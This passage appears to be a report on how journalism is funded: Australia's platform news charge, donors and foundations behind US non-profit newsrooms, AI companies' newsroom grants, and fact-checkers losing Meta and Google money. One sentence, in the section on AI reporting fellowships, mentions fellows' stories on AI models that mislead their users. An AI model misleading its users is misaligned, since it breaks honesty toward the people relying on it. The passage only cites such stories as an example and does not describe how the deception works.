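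Publishers as a whole also get more when the platform pays the charge, A$110 million instead of A$73.3 million or less. Yet Country Press Australia's president, Damian Morgan, told AdNews that collecting the charge would not be the best outcome and that he wanted platforms to sign deals. A regional publisher may value working with Google for reasons beyond the fee, such as help with technology or reaching readers.

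The payments cover only a small part of a reporter's salary. A$11,000 is about 12 per cent of an assumed salary of A$90,000, and about 7 per cent of an assumed A$150,000 for a specialist who could test AI systems. The *Journalism Assistance Fund*, a government grant, already pays A$13,000 a year for each eligible full-time journalist.

But several platforms could pay at once, each adding to the fund. If three identical platforms all refused to deal, each unit would be worth A$33,000, more than a third of the A$90,000 salary. Publishers would have little idea in advance how many platforms would pay in a given year. An editor can't sensibly hire a reporter for a long investigation using money that disappears as soon as the platforms sign deals.

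The definition of an eligible worker suits investigative reporting and fact-checking well. As quoted by JWS, it covers roles that mainly involve "discovering, investigating, verifying, recording or reporting core news content" (news about public affairs) or exercising editorial control over that content. Someone who spends a year checking a company's documents therefore counts as much as someone who writes five stories a day. A data scientist who tests chatbots for a newsroom would probably count too, but a lawyer who vets the articles probably would not. Presenters and commentators don't count. Henderson wanted to add commentators because newspapers often employ their most senior journalists to write opinion.

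As with Google's money in Canada, though, the payment doesn't depend on what a reporter covers, so a publisher trying to maximise it would hire the cheapest reporters.

### Keeping staff after the payment

According to Eisenberg, the law as passed requires applicants to prove how many editorial workers they employ and to keep that number for the following year. The communications department can excuse a shortfall if, for example, the publisher has tried to fill a vacancy. Eisenberg's account contradicts Man of Many's claim on 13 August that a publisher could take money for its reporters and then dismiss them.

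This condition could protect more jobs than the size of the payment suggests. Suppose a publisher with 100 editorial workers, each earning A$90,000, receives A$1.1 million and would have to repay it all if it cut staff. Dismissing ten people would save A$900,000 but lose the A$1.1 million, so the publisher would be better off keeping them. Dismissing 20 would save A$1.8 million, more than the repayment, so the condition would no longer deter the cuts. If the penalty turned out to be milder than full repayment, it would protect fewer jobs.

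The deals that the government prefers carry no such condition. A publisher can also have deals with one platform and collect a share of the charge paid by another. In the example, a group with 2,000 staff could receive A$18.3 million from a platform that made deals and A$22 million from an identical platform that paid the charge.

### Who could influence the reporting

The fund pays newspapers by a headcount formula, so no minister decides how much a particular one gets. Henderson complained in the same speech that the government had excluded News Corp from some earlier journalism grants. Under the formula, ministers couldn't exclude a registered publisher without changing the rules for others too.

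The communications minister can, however, use regulations to alter the 1.2 weighting, give freelancers a different weight, define diverse communities and change the minimum sum the fund must hold before it pays out. Suppose the 9,000 units consist of 6,000 ordinary workers and 2,500 who count for 1.2. Raising the weight to 1.5 would increase the total to 9,750 units and cut the value of each to about A$10,150. The group with 2,000 ordinary workers would lose A$1.7 million of its A$22 million. That could annoy a large publisher, but it would be a clumsy way to punish one, because every other large publisher would lose in proportion. Either house of Parliament can also normally overturn regulations.

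Registration may be a weaker point. ACMA, the media regulator, decides which businesses produce enough core news to qualify, and in January 2026 it removed Man of Many and two other lifestyle publishers from its register. Man of Many says ACMA changed its interpretation of the rules while the site's articles stayed the same. The publisher has an interest in saying so, and it is reasonable to dispute whether a men's lifestyle site should qualify. But a regulator that can reinterpret the definition could also exclude a publisher for worse reasons. Man of Many compares the fewer than 100 registered corporations with the 2,864 news outlets that ACMA counts in Australia, which exaggerates the exclusion because one corporation can own dozens of outlets.

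The communications department runs the fund itself, not through an arm's-length body. Officials have little discretion over the A$99 million, because a formula allocates it, but more over the A$5.5 million in small grants. Henderson doubted that the government would vet those grants properly. The department must report to Parliament every year, and the minister must review the scheme, but the reviewer does not have to be from outside government.

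Platforms can influence newsrooms far more through deals than through the charge. The offset is the same whichever large publisher receives the money, so a platform still under its limits with other groups could drop a newspaper that had investigated its chatbots, move the money to another group and save just as much on its charge. If the platform paid the charge instead, the newspaper would have no contract to lose. Google, Meta and Microsoft all sell AI products, so a newsroom covering AI is safest when they pay the charge, the outcome the law makes most expensive for them.

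### Why chatbots fall outside the law

The law doesn't cover a search service that uses large language models, the technology behind chatbots, as its sole or main method. According to KPMG, this excludes stand-alone AI services that generate answers without searching the internet, but not search engines that use a model to summarise their results. The law therefore still covers Google's AI Overviews. A chatbot that searches the web before answering is harder to classify, because a language model may still be its main method.

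Mulino defended the exclusion in the Australian Treasury's *Interview with Melissa Clarke, AM, ABC Radio National* (2026), saying the government was dealing with AI separately, including through work on copyright to protect creative producers. That work may lead to payments for news, but it had not done so when the law passed. Nearly one in ten Australians reported getting news from tools such as ChatGPT in 2026, according to a University of Canberra report cited by PIJI, a research body on public interest journalism.

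The exclusion may also shrink the charge over time. If A$1 billion of the example platform's advertising moved from its search engine to a stand-alone assistant, its charge would fall by A$27.5 million, even if the assistant relied just as heavily on newspapers' work. Man of Many wants to delete the exclusion, which would extend the law to large AI search services with enough Australian advertising. A company that earned its money from subscriptions would still owe nothing, so a levy on AI companies would need a base other than advertising revenue.

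### Meta's trade objection

Meta (2026) argued in June that the draft law "plainly violates" the free trade agreement between Australia and the United States, which requires Australia to treat American companies no less favourably than its own in services, investment and digital products. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta accuses Australia of breaching trade pact over news bargaining tax* that Meta also objected to the draft's tax on its total Australian revenue. The government later narrowed the tax base to advertising revenue, which addressed part of that objection but not the claim of discrimination.

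The thresholds don't mention nationality, and TikTok has a Chinese parent company. But the government knew which companies would meet them, and no Australian platform comes close. CCIA's narrower argument looks stronger. Article 11.9.2(a) of the agreement bars governments from making an advantage depend on meeting domestic-content requirements, and a platform gets the offset only by spending on Australian news businesses. Australia could reply that the offset rewards spending on reporting about Australia, not the purchase of local goods. No tribunal has ruled on either argument, and Meta can't sue under the agreement, which leaves disputes to the two governments.

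The United States could retaliate without winning a case. Australian media reported in April that the Trump administration had likened the plan to "foreign extortion", according to Bloomberg Law's *Australia's Albanese Stands Firm on News Tax for Tech Companies* (2026). Fei Gao's *Why some US Republicans want to punish Australia over new charges* (2026) reports that some Republicans called for retaliation after the law passed. Gao had earlier compared the plan with the digital services taxes that President Trump has threatened to punish. Countries adopt such taxes because older rules give them little right to tax companies that sell to their residents from abroad. Eisenberg's research centre had wanted a plain tax on platforms, with the proceeds shared among publishers. She suspects that trade considerations helped produce the more complicated design, which American critics still opposed.

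### The first returns

The day after the vote, Country Press Australia said its members were ready to sign deals (GXpress, *CPA 'ready to work' with big tech after NBI passage*, 2026). As of early December, there are no public reports of a qualifying new deal or a payment from the fund. Platforms have until the end of December to file returns for the first year, 2025–26, and they pay within 21 days of their assessment.

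The charge could raise a lot of money in its first year. A platform must sign its deals before its own accounting year ends, and Google and Meta both close their books on 31 December. Their first charge therefore relates to 2025, which ended more than seven months before the law passed. Meta correctly called the measure retroactive. It had stopped renewing its Australian deals in 2024, so it may have few to offset its first charge, although transitional rules accept a wider range of agreements, including some with unregistered publishers. Google and Meta have until 31 December 2026 to sign deals that count for that year.

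Nobody can yet measure the law's effect on reporting. If platforms pay the charge, the department will collect evidence of each applicant's editorial headcount every year, and researchers could compare newsrooms before and after the payments. If platforms sign deals instead, as ministers hope, publishers won't have to disclose how they spent the money, and the effect will be much harder to measure.

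## Foundations and individual donors

Foundations and individual donors fund news voluntarily, whereas the law requires British households and, in Australia, the largest platforms to pay for it. Legislatures cannot cut this funding, but donors can end it at any time. In the United States, where federal funding for public broadcasting ended in 2025, donors provide most of the income of more than 400 digital news non-profits and have helped keep many public radio stations open.

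Governments still play a part in donor funding through the tax system. American donors can deduct charitable gifts from their taxable income, which saves a top-rate taxpayer up to about 35 cents in federal tax for each dollar given. Other taxpayers in effect pay part of the gift, though the donor alone chooses the newsroom. A newsroom needs charitable status to receive deductible gifts, and the tax authorities can withdraw that status. The Institute for Nonprofit News, whose members include most American non-profit newsrooms, lists threats to charitable status among the problems of 2025 (INN, 2026).

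### How a gift becomes reporting

With general support, a donor gives to the newsroom as a whole and the editor decides how to spend the money. ProPublica, an investigative non-profit in New York, began this way in 2008. Herbert and Marion Sandler, who had sold their mortgage lender, promised it about $10 million a year and left the choice of stories to Paul Steiger, a former managing editor of *The Wall Street Journal*. ProPublica could therefore hire experienced reporters before it had any readers. It also lets other outlets republish its investigations for free, which a newspaper that depends on subscriptions can't easily afford to do.

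The Sandlers' old firm had sold a kind of adjustable mortgage that critics blamed for the housing crash. ProPublica won a Pulitzer in 2011 for reporting on Wall Street's part in that crash, but the series examined banks and a hedge fund, not lenders like the Sandlers' firm. That could have happened without anyone protecting the founders, but a newsroom with one dominant donor will struggle to prove that nobody did.

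A project grant pays for reporting on a subject that the donor has agreed to fund. In 2022 a foundation run by the family of Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, promised ProPublica $5 million over three years for reporting on pandemic preparedness. The foundation had paid about a third of the money when his exchange collapsed, and ProPublica set that money aside to return it. ProPublica, which now spends more than $40 million a year, could absorb the loss. A small newsroom that had hired three reporters because of the promise would probably have had to lay them off.

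In matched giving, a large donor adds to whatever readers give during a campaign. INN's national campaign, NewsMatch, has raised more than $400 million since 2017 and matches some gifts one-to-one, according to Media Nation's *Nonprofit local news is growing, but the revenue mix remains unbalanced* (2025). How much of that is new money depends on how readers respond. Dean Karlan and John List tested matching on about 50,000 past donors to an American political charity and reported in 2007 that it raised income per letter by 19 per cent. More generous matches did no better than one-to-one. If newsroom readers behave the same way, a campaign that would have raised $50,000 without a match would raise $59,500 from readers, and the sponsor would add the same amount. Only $9,500 of the increase would come from readers, and the sponsor might have given its share anyway.

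Fellowships pay reporters to work in newsrooms that the funder does not run. ProPublica pays local newspaper reporters' salaries for a year while they stay at their papers and work with a ProPublica editor. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a non-profit, recruits early-career reporters and places them at national outlets. When a fellowship ends, the host has to find the money for the salary or lose the reporter.

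Pooled funds combine money from several donors. In 2023 the MacArthur and Knight foundations and 20 other funders launched Press Forward, which promised more than $500 million for American local news over five years. A year later its pooled fund gave $100,000 each to 205 small newsrooms. Press Forward's *Open Call on Infrastructure* then offered grants of $500,000 to $1.5 million over three years for services that many newsrooms could share. Press Forward says it received 565 applications, which funders and local news leaders reviewed together. According to MediaPost's *Press Forward Invests $22.7M In Newsroom Infrastructure Projects*, 22 applicants shared $22.7 million for work such as safety training for reporters and a guide to covering disasters.

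A pool can work like an arm's-length body, since no single donor chooses the recipients. But Press Forward's members give most of its money directly to recipients they choose themselves, rather than through the pool, and count it towards the total, according to a Press Forward notice reposted by Granted AI, a grants listing site. The foundations might have made some of those grants without Press Forward.

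### What non-profit newsrooms live on

INN surveys its members every January about the previous year. *Revenue & Expenses* (Holcomb, 2026) combines their answers with some estimates and reports that 429 newsrooms together had more than $750 million in income in 2025, a record. The total excludes public broadcasters and newsrooms that opened during the year. Each dollar amount in the table is the listed share multiplied by $750 million.

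| Source | Share of income | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|
| Foundations | 48% | $360 million |
| Individuals giving more than $5,000 | 21% | $160 million |
| Individuals giving less | 12% | $90 million |
| Earned income, such as advertising, events and subscriptions | 17% | $130 million |
| Other charitable income | 2% | $15 million |

Foundations and large donors therefore supply almost seven dollars in ten. The foundations' share has fallen from nearly two-thirds in 2011, according to a Pew Research Center figure cited by Nieman Lab, but most of that fall had happened by 2018. A report for the Wyncote Foundation puts earned income higher, at a quarter to a third, partly because it counts memberships. It still concludes that philanthropists will probably have to support these newsrooms for a long time, according to Local News Initiative's *Searching for sustainability* (2026).

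The sums are small compared with the income donors would have to replace. American newspapers earned about $49 billion from advertising alone in 2005, more than 60 times what INN's members now receive from all sources.

Money is also unevenly spread among the recipients. The median newsroom had an income of $525,000, and the half with no more than that together received at most $113 million, or about 15 per cent of the total. A typical newsroom has five major donors, whose gifts average $32,000. Its 317 small donors give $110 on average, or about $35,000 altogether, so losing one major donor would reduce its income by nearly as much as losing all the small ones.

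The median newsroom spends $449,000 a year. If it devotes 62 per cent of that to editorial work, as INN's members do overall, it has about $278,000 for reporting and editing. A series that cost as much as the *News and Observer*'s probation investigation, $216,500, would take more than three-quarters of that budget. Fundraising rose from 10 per cent of the members' spending in 2019 to 16 per cent in 2025.

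INN finds that non-profit news is becoming more local and more general. Newsrooms that put daily news first made up 19 per cent of members in 2017 and 48 per cent in 2025. These outlets may be the only ones covering a town council, but they typically have a staff of four, so they are unlikely to investigate an AI company. Investigative outlets publish a median of 12 stories a month and have 19 republishing partners, while daily news outlets publish 42 stories and have five partners.

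Concentration among donors is harder to see in these averages. MacArthur helped start Press Forward, gave to the emergency fund for public radio, paid for a special NewsMatch fund for public media and supports the Pulitzer Center's AI fellowships. Knight backs Press Forward and the emergency fund, and both foundations help pay for INN's survey. If either foundation changed its priorities, newsrooms could lose several apparently separate sources of income at once.

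### Replacing the federal money

The end of federal funding for public broadcasting tested how far donations can replace government money. In August 2025 six foundations pledged $36.5 million for stations at risk, according to the MacArthur Foundation. Of that, $26.5 million went to the Public Media Bridge Fund, which makes grants and cheap loans to the most vulnerable stations. MacArthur gave the other $10 million directly to stations, programmes and organisations.

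| Money | Amount | Compared with one year's appropriation |
|---|---|---|
| Federal appropriation, fiscal year 2025 | $535 million | 100% |
| Six foundations' pledge, August 2025 | $36.5 million | 7% |
| Bridge Fund, total raised by October 2026 | $87 million | 16% |
| Two large gifts to NPR | $113 million | 21% |

The appropriation came every year, while the pledge was an emergency measure. The comparison is a little unfair to the foundations, since they wanted to save about 115 stations that were losing more than 30 per cent of their budgets, not replace the whole sum. The $26.5 million comes to about $230,000 for each of those stations. The foundations have done well by that narrower test. ABC News' *Public Media Co's bridge fund for nonprofit radio stations* (2026) reports that the fund has since stabilised 186 public radio stations and is trying to raise another $38 million.

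Angry listeners also gave money. Folkenflik (2026), in *Rage-giving, innovation and cuts*, reports that WNIN in Evansville, Indiana, lost $1.5 million in state and federal money, roughly half its budget. Members gave just over $1 million, about 40 per cent more than usual, which implies roughly $300,000 in extra giving, or a fifth of the loss. WNIN also dismissed 20 per cent of its staff and received a Bridge Fund grant. The station survived and expected to end the year with a surplus, but this does not show that it maintained its service.

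South Dakota Public Broadcasting dismissed seven of its 11 journalists because it had promised the state full coverage of the legislature and school sport in return for continued funding. It then raised a record $8 million from donors, who set no such conditions. It hired back Lori Walsh, a presenter, but without her two producers or her full programme.

Gifts also went to places with donors, while the stations most dependent on federal money were generally in places with few. NPR, which received less than 2 per cent of its income directly from the federal government, got two gifts, of $80 million and $33 million. Together they exceed the total the Bridge Fund has raised, although NPR intended part of the smaller gift to help stations and has cut the fees it charges them. At Smoky Hills, a public broadcaster in Kansas, a Bridge Fund grant covered a little more than half of the loss, according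 to KQ2, a local television station.

Public media outlets told INN that some corporate sponsors had withdrawn to avoid the political argument. Jennifer Ferro, who runs KCRW in Los Angeles, told Folkenflik that donations were gradually returning towards their old level. Delmarva Public Radio in Maryland, by contrast, raised its membership income by another 20 per cent in the second year, after spending part of its Bridge Fund grant on better software for reaching donors. Poynter concluded in October 2026 that philanthropy had helped prevent widespread closures but many stations remained vulnerable.

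### What researchers have found about donors' influence

The most detailed study, *Foundation Funding and the Boundaries of Journalism* (Scott, Bunce and Wright, 2019), covers international non-profit news. It draws on 74 interviews with the most active foundations in that field and the journalists they supported. It found that foundations generally did not try to influence the content directly. Martin Scott, writing for the Global Investigative Journalism Network, explained that interference would damage the reputation of the outlet the foundation was paying for.

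The money still led journalists to take on tasks other than reporting, and it gave them reasons to produce longer articles on the foundations' chosen themes, away from the day's news, with effects they could point to. For an editor who already wanted to cover those themes, this probably amounted to support for investigative reporting. An editor with a promising story on another subject had to find the money elsewhere.

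Patrick Ferrucci and Jacob Nelson reached a harsher conclusion in *The New Advertisers* (2019), based on more than 40 interviews with journalists at American digital non-profits and staff of the foundations that fund them. They likened foundations to twentieth-century advertisers, but wrote that foundation money was "often premised on editorial influence" (quoted in Nieman Lab, 2020). Many journalists were deeply sceptical of their funders when they could speak anonymously.

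The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Both describe donors who fund subjects they care about, and they differ mainly over whether that counts as influence. Their respondents also differed, and a large foreign-affairs outlet with several funders can refuse a grant more easily than a small American one with two.

Rodney Benson, a media scholar at New York University who has studied the economics of foundation support in the United States, argues that the targets and conditions attached to grants can create a conflict of interest, or the appearance of one, even when nobody interferes. He recommends longer grants that aren't tied to projects or other conditions, and more small donors. Lincoln (2025) reviewed research on journalism philanthropy and found that Benson's was almost the only political-economic work, and that research in general had not kept up with the growth in funding.

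The evidence of influence is therefore clearest for the choice of topics, followed by the length and style of stories. The evidence on framing is much weaker, because interviews can't establish whether a grant changed how an article treated its subject. That would require comparing funded articles with similar unfunded ones. Suppressed stories are even harder to find, so these studies neither rule out suppression nor show that it is common.

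Surveys offer little evidence about pressure from funders. INN's 2026 survey covered 412 newsrooms and asked about political pressure, but its published results don't measure pressure from funders. They do show that 36 per cent of newsrooms blamed the political climate for a fall in charitable income. A donor who quietly stops giving to avoid controversy can affect reporting as much as one who pressures an editor. In an older survey of 63 foundations that gave to media, 43 per cent had increased the media's share of their giving over five years, and many were not pursuing advocacy goals, according to Media Impact Funders. These findings call for caution because the association represents the funders whose influence is in question.

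### Donors who pay for reporting on AI

AI is a hard case because many potential funders of such reporting have strong views about AI or shares in AI companies. In late 2025 NBC News reported that OpenAI had threatened legal action against non-profits that criticised it. The reporter was a Tarbell fellow, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, was a Tarbell donor and one of the groups in the story. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reports that OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid for the reporting, and that NBC added a disclosure to the article.

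Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* also lists Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as funders of the centre. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Moskovitz and Tallinn both worry about catastrophic risks from AI, and both were early investors in Anthropic, OpenAI's rival. A critic could therefore object to their views, their financial interests, or both.

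The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a hostile newsletter article, makes a cruder version of the charge and treats the cost per story as part of the scandal. The *News and Observer*'s series cost $21,650 an article, so $7,600 would be cheap for investigative work. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* raises the more serious objection that donors who want the public to worry about AI are paying for the reporters who write about it. It cites fellows' stories on AI models that mislead their users and on data centres' energy use.

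Tarbell replies that it has a strict firewall, and that fellows and their editors choose assignments and angles without its involvement. Coefficient Giving says it has no part in coverage decisions. People at Bloomberg, NBC and the Verge's parent company told Tani that fellows work under the host newsroom's editors. Fellows have also published favourable stories about AI, and critical ones about both OpenAI and Anthropic. Tani nonetheless thinks editors should hesitate to accept reporters paid by an organisation with a point of view. His own outlet, Semafor, had ended an agreement for a Tarbell fellow after several weeks, without publishing any of the fellow's work.

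The firewall is a good answer to the charge that donors dictate stories, but it doesn't cover what happens before a fellow arrives. Tarbell chooses the fellows and, in its 2025 programme, gave them a ten-week course on covering AI before placements of about nine months. It could favour people who already think AI is dangerous at that stage, even if nobody interfered with their stories later. Comparing fellows' articles with those of colleagues on the same beat would be a way to check, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

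In the NBC case, the donor's funding should have been disclosed from the start, because the donor was a subject of the article. But OpenAI did not dispute the reporting, and readers can check the article against the legal documents regardless of who paid for it. Without Tarbell, NBC might not have had a reporter free to pursue the story.

The MacArthur and Ford foundations, which help pay for the Pulitzer Center's AI reporting, have no AI company to promote. One of the Center's first AI fellows, Ari Sen of *The Dallas Morning News*, reported in 2022 that colleges had monitored student protests with a service sold as a way to prevent suicides and shootings. Reporters can investigate how public bodies use AI without access to an AI laboratory. But MacArthur and Ford have their own views on AI. Both belong to Humanity AI, a coalition that in 2025 promised $500 million to give the public more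 say in how the technology develops.

### Grants from AI companies

OpenAI and Microsoft also fund newsrooms, mainly to help them use AI. In 2024 they promised the Lenfest Institute $5 million in grants and $5 million in credits for their products, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project* (2024). Five city news organisations, including *The Seattle Times* and *The Minnesota Star Tribune*, were each to receive $500,000 for a specialist on a two-year contract. OpenAI says the specialists will mostly work on improving the business and introducing AI tools. The grants therefore bring more people who understand AI into newsrooms, but for work other than examining the companies that make it.

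In July 2026 OpenAI promised another $5 million and $3 million in credits over two years to the American Journalism Project, which funds local non-profit newsrooms. Tom Rubin, OpenAI's head of intellectual property and content, told Axios that such partnerships serve the company's mission and are not a commercial necessity (*OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news*, 2026). In September OpenAI extended its support to journalism schools, starting with the City University of New York and Northwestern University (OpenAI, 2026). Students who learn to report with one company's tools may come to depend on them, though knowing the tools well may also help students find their faults.

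Nobody has shown that any of these grants stopped a story about OpenAI. The clearer risk is that the funding will end. CJR reports that Google and Facebook, now Meta, each committed more than $250 million to journalism over three years, and that Meta then wound down most of its arrangements. The Pulitzer Center notes that technology companies often concentrated these programmes where regulators put the most pressure on them. When Axios asked Sarabeth Berman, who runs the American Journalism Project, whether AI companies might one day pull out as Meta did, she said it was "totally a possibility".

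## How fact-checking organisations are funded

Google, Meta and TikTok have paid for much of the world's fact-checking, but Google and Meta have been withdrawing their funding since 2025. Few fact-checking organisations can sell their verdicts to readers. People who believe a false post rarely look for a correction, so a fact-check does the most good when it reaches people who have seen the post, and usually only the platform can show it to them.

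The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), part of the Poynter Institute, sets standards for fact-checking organisations and surveys its members every year. Its *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026) covers 141 organisations in 71 countries, or 77.5 per cent of the membership. Some organisations did not answer every question.

| Situation in 2025 | Share | Organisations answering |
|---|---|---|
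| Budget below $500,000 | 74.5% | 141 |
| Budget of $1 million or more | 17.0% | 141 |
| Ten or fewer full-time staff | 61.7% | 141 |
| Cut full-time staff | 38.3% | 141 |
| Financially vulnerable or in crisis | 76.0% | 137 |
| At least half of income from one source | 56.9% | 137 |
| Meta supplied more than half of income | 37.7% | 85 |

Of 137 fact-checking organisations, 96.4 per cent publish every check free of charge. Grants supplied an average of 46.2 per cent of their income and Meta 34.3 per cent, down from 45.5 per cent in 2024. IFCN gives these averages for the 137 organisations, but its averages for all sources add up to about 128 per cent, so they can't all cover the same group. IFCN probably excluded organisations from a source's average if they left that source blank, in which case Meta's true average share across the whole group would be lower. The last row of the table is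 more reliable, and shows that 32 organisations depended on Meta for most of their money.

Some of the grant money also came from platforms. More than half of the 137 organisations received support from IFCN, partly through a fund that Google and YouTube started with $13.2 million in 2022.

In the survey, 12 of the 137 organisations (8.8 per cent) described themselves as in crisis, for example because they might have to close within six months. The survey doesn't count closures, but the Reporters' Lab at Duke University, which tracks fact-checkers worldwide, counted 437 active ones in mid-2026, 27 fewer than at the 2024 peak, according to PolitiFact's *At GlobalFact 2026, fact-checkers report challenges*. That drop is net of new projects, so the number of closures may be higher. In the survey, 45.3 per cent of organisations reported a fall in income in 2025. Organisations also checked fewer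 subjects. The share that checked claims about technology fell from 58.4 to 43.1 per cent in a year, a bad sign for scrutiny of AI companies.

### How Meta's programme works

Facebook began paying outside fact-checkers in December 2016, after criticism of the false stories that had spread on it during the American election. By early 2025 nearly 160 projects took part, about a third of those active worldwide, according to Reporters' Lab's *2025 census*.

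Meta's software queues suspicious posts for fact-checkers. Meta's *How fact-checking works* lists the signals the software uses, which include users flagging a post as false and comments expressing disbelief. Meta may show such a post to fewer people before anyone has checked it. Fact-checkers can also pick posts themselves. They check posts independently, by calling sources, consulting public data or examining images, and choose one of six ratings: False, Altered, Partly False, Missing Context, Satire or True.

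Meta pays its fact-checking partners for articles they link to specific posts, according to Dhaka Tribune's *How Meta’s fact-checking program works* (2025). Full Fact's *Funding* states that the amount the British organisation is entitled to depends on how much checking it does, and lists yearly payments from Meta of between £232,400 and £373,510. Full Fact's *How our fact checking work with Meta makes a real-world difference* (2025) reports that it checked 2,596 cases from January 2019 to January 2025. At £300,000 a year, that is about £700 a case.

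The rating determines what Meta does with a post. Meta adds a notice to the post, warns people who are about to share it and notifies those who already have. It sharply reduces the distribution of posts rated False or Altered, and stops recommending any post that a partner has found a problem with. Accounts that repeatedly share such posts can lose the right to advertise or earn money. Software also finds and labels near-identical copies, so one check can cover many posts. The software generally doesn't label posts that make the same claim in different words, because a small change of wording can make a false claim true.

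These payments influence what organisations check. A partner earns money for checking a post on Facebook, Instagram or Threads, but not for checking a company's press release about its chatbot. According to PolitiFact's account, published by iMEdD Lab, Meta set the programme's scope from the start. Meta did not let its partners rate posts by politicians, who are among the people fact-checkers most want to check. Organisations could still check politicians if they had other funding.

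### The end of the American programme

On 7 January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would stop using outside fact-checkers in the United States, calling them "too politically biased" (UTS (2025)). Ten American partners lost their contracts. Meta also stopped demoting posts that fact-checkers had found false and stopped recording strikes against American accounts that shared them. It replaced the fact-checkers with Community Notes, which users write. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of policy, told Fox News that a note carries no penalty.

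Some evidence supports the accusation of bias, since platforms and fact-checkers have acted against American conservatives more often than against liberals. But *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (Mosleh, Yang et al., 2024) found that conservative accounts on Twitter also shared more low-quality news, even when politically balanced groups of ordinary people judged the quality. Neutral rules can therefore lead to unequal penalties. The study didn't test whether fact-checkers are biased in choosing which claims to examine.

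Meta's fact-checking programme continues outside the United States, but the company has renewed contracts for 2026 at reduced rates, according to media reports cited in the Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*. On 9 September 2026 Meta said it had begun testing Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America, as a step towards replacing its fact-checking partners there, but gave no date for replacing them. The Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its content decisions, asked it not to treat notes as a substitute for fact-checking (The Straits Times, *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes*, 2026).

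Google never ran a programme like Meta's, but it gave grants and displayed fact-checks prominently in search results, using a tag called ClaimReview that publishers added to their pages. Fact-checkers had tagged more than 250,000 articles by mid-2025, when Google announced that it was retiring the feature. A spokesperson called this a "minor cleanup" that had no effect on traffic in the company's tests (Poynter (2025)). Google also stopped funding AAP FactCheck, the fact-checking service of Australia's national news agency.

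In 2024, more than £1 million of Full Fact's £2.9 million income came from Google or funds that Google supports. Full Fact (2025) announced that Google had cancelled or not renewed all of this funding, and blamed the company's wish to please the Trump administration. Google's motive is an inference, although Meta's move had come just before Trump took office. Full Fact then cut 11 posts, about a quarter of its workforce, and is probably producing fewer checks than a year earlier, its head of public affairs told Tobitt (2026). It kept the rights to the AI tools that Google's money had helped to build. It has since found a large foundation grant and more monthly donors, but these don't replace all the lost funding.

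### What a fact-check achieves

The case for replacing this money depends partly on whether fact-checks change what people believe. *The global effectiveness of fact-checking* (Porter and Wood, 2021) reports simultaneous experiments in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and Britain that tested 22 published fact-checks. Some participants saw only a false claim, some saw the claim followed by the fact-check, and some saw neither. The fact-checks reduced belief in the falsehoods by 0.59 points on a five-point scale, whereas seeing a falsehood alone raised belief by less than 0.07 points. Most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later.

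Carey, Guess and colleagues (2022) followed people in the United States, Britain and Canada over time for *The ephemeral effects of fact-checks on COVID-19 misperceptions*. Fact-checks at first corrected false beliefs about the virus, especially among the people most likely to hold them, but the improvement did not last even when people saw checks repeatedly. This suggests that the effect of one correction fades when people keep hearing the false claim, though the pandemic may be an unusually hard case because false claims were repeated so often.

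Correcting people's factual beliefs also may not change their politics. Nyhan, Porter and colleagues (2020), in *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, corrected false statements that Donald Trump had made during the 2016 campaign. His supporters' factual beliefs became more accurate, but their opinion of him did not change. This result supports funding fact-checks to inform people about facts such as the crime rate, but not to swing votes.

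Labels on posts work too, at least in experiments. *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024) combined 21 experiments with 14,133 participants. Warning labels cut belief in false headlines by 27.6 per cent and willingness to share them by 24.7 per cent. Among participants who trusted fact-checkers least, the reductions were 12.9 and 16.7 per cent.

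Effects on real platforms are smaller. The economist Julia Cagé and her colleagues obtained records of stories that AFP's fact-checkers had proposed in editorial meetings, and compared those they checked with those they dropped. In *Fact-Checking and Misinformation* (2025), Cagé, Gallo and colleagues estimate that a check reduced a story's circulation on Facebook by about 8 per cent and made users more likely to delete posts containing the story. The comparison is good because editors had considered both sets of stories, though they may have dropped stories that were already losing circulation. Many people had plausibly seen a story before the check appeared, which would explain the modest figure.

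Meta's own figures look far more impressive. In its reports under the EU's disinformation code, Meta says that a little under half of the people who start to share a labelled post stop after seeing the warning. But people often abandon a share for other reasons, and Meta has not published the rate for similar posts without a warning.

### Community Notes

On X, and now on Meta's platforms in the United States, volunteers write notes that add context to a post, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful or unhelpful. The platform publishes a note only if enough raters who usually disagree find it helpful. This rule makes it hard for one political camp to control the system and gives readers a reason to trust the notes, but a correct note on a divisive subject may never appear.

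Community Notes covers few of the claims that professional fact-checkers debunk. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found that only 3.0 per cent of the Instagram posts that AFP's American bureau had debunked since April 2025 had a note. The rate on X was 20.5 per cent. Posts without a note included false claims about children's vaccines and voter fraud. Meta replied that its system is young and that it now puts notes on twice as many posts a day as its American partners used to label. Both sides can be right, since volunteers may correct many posts that AFP never looked at, but nobody outside Meta can tell whether those posts matter as much. Mantzarlis was the first director of IFCN, so his sympathies are with professionals, but anyone can repeat his test.

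Speed is the other weakness. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a research group, analysed 1.76 million notes written on X up to March 2025 and found that more than 90 per cent were never published. Those that were took an average of 14 days to appear in 2025, down from more than 100 in 2022.

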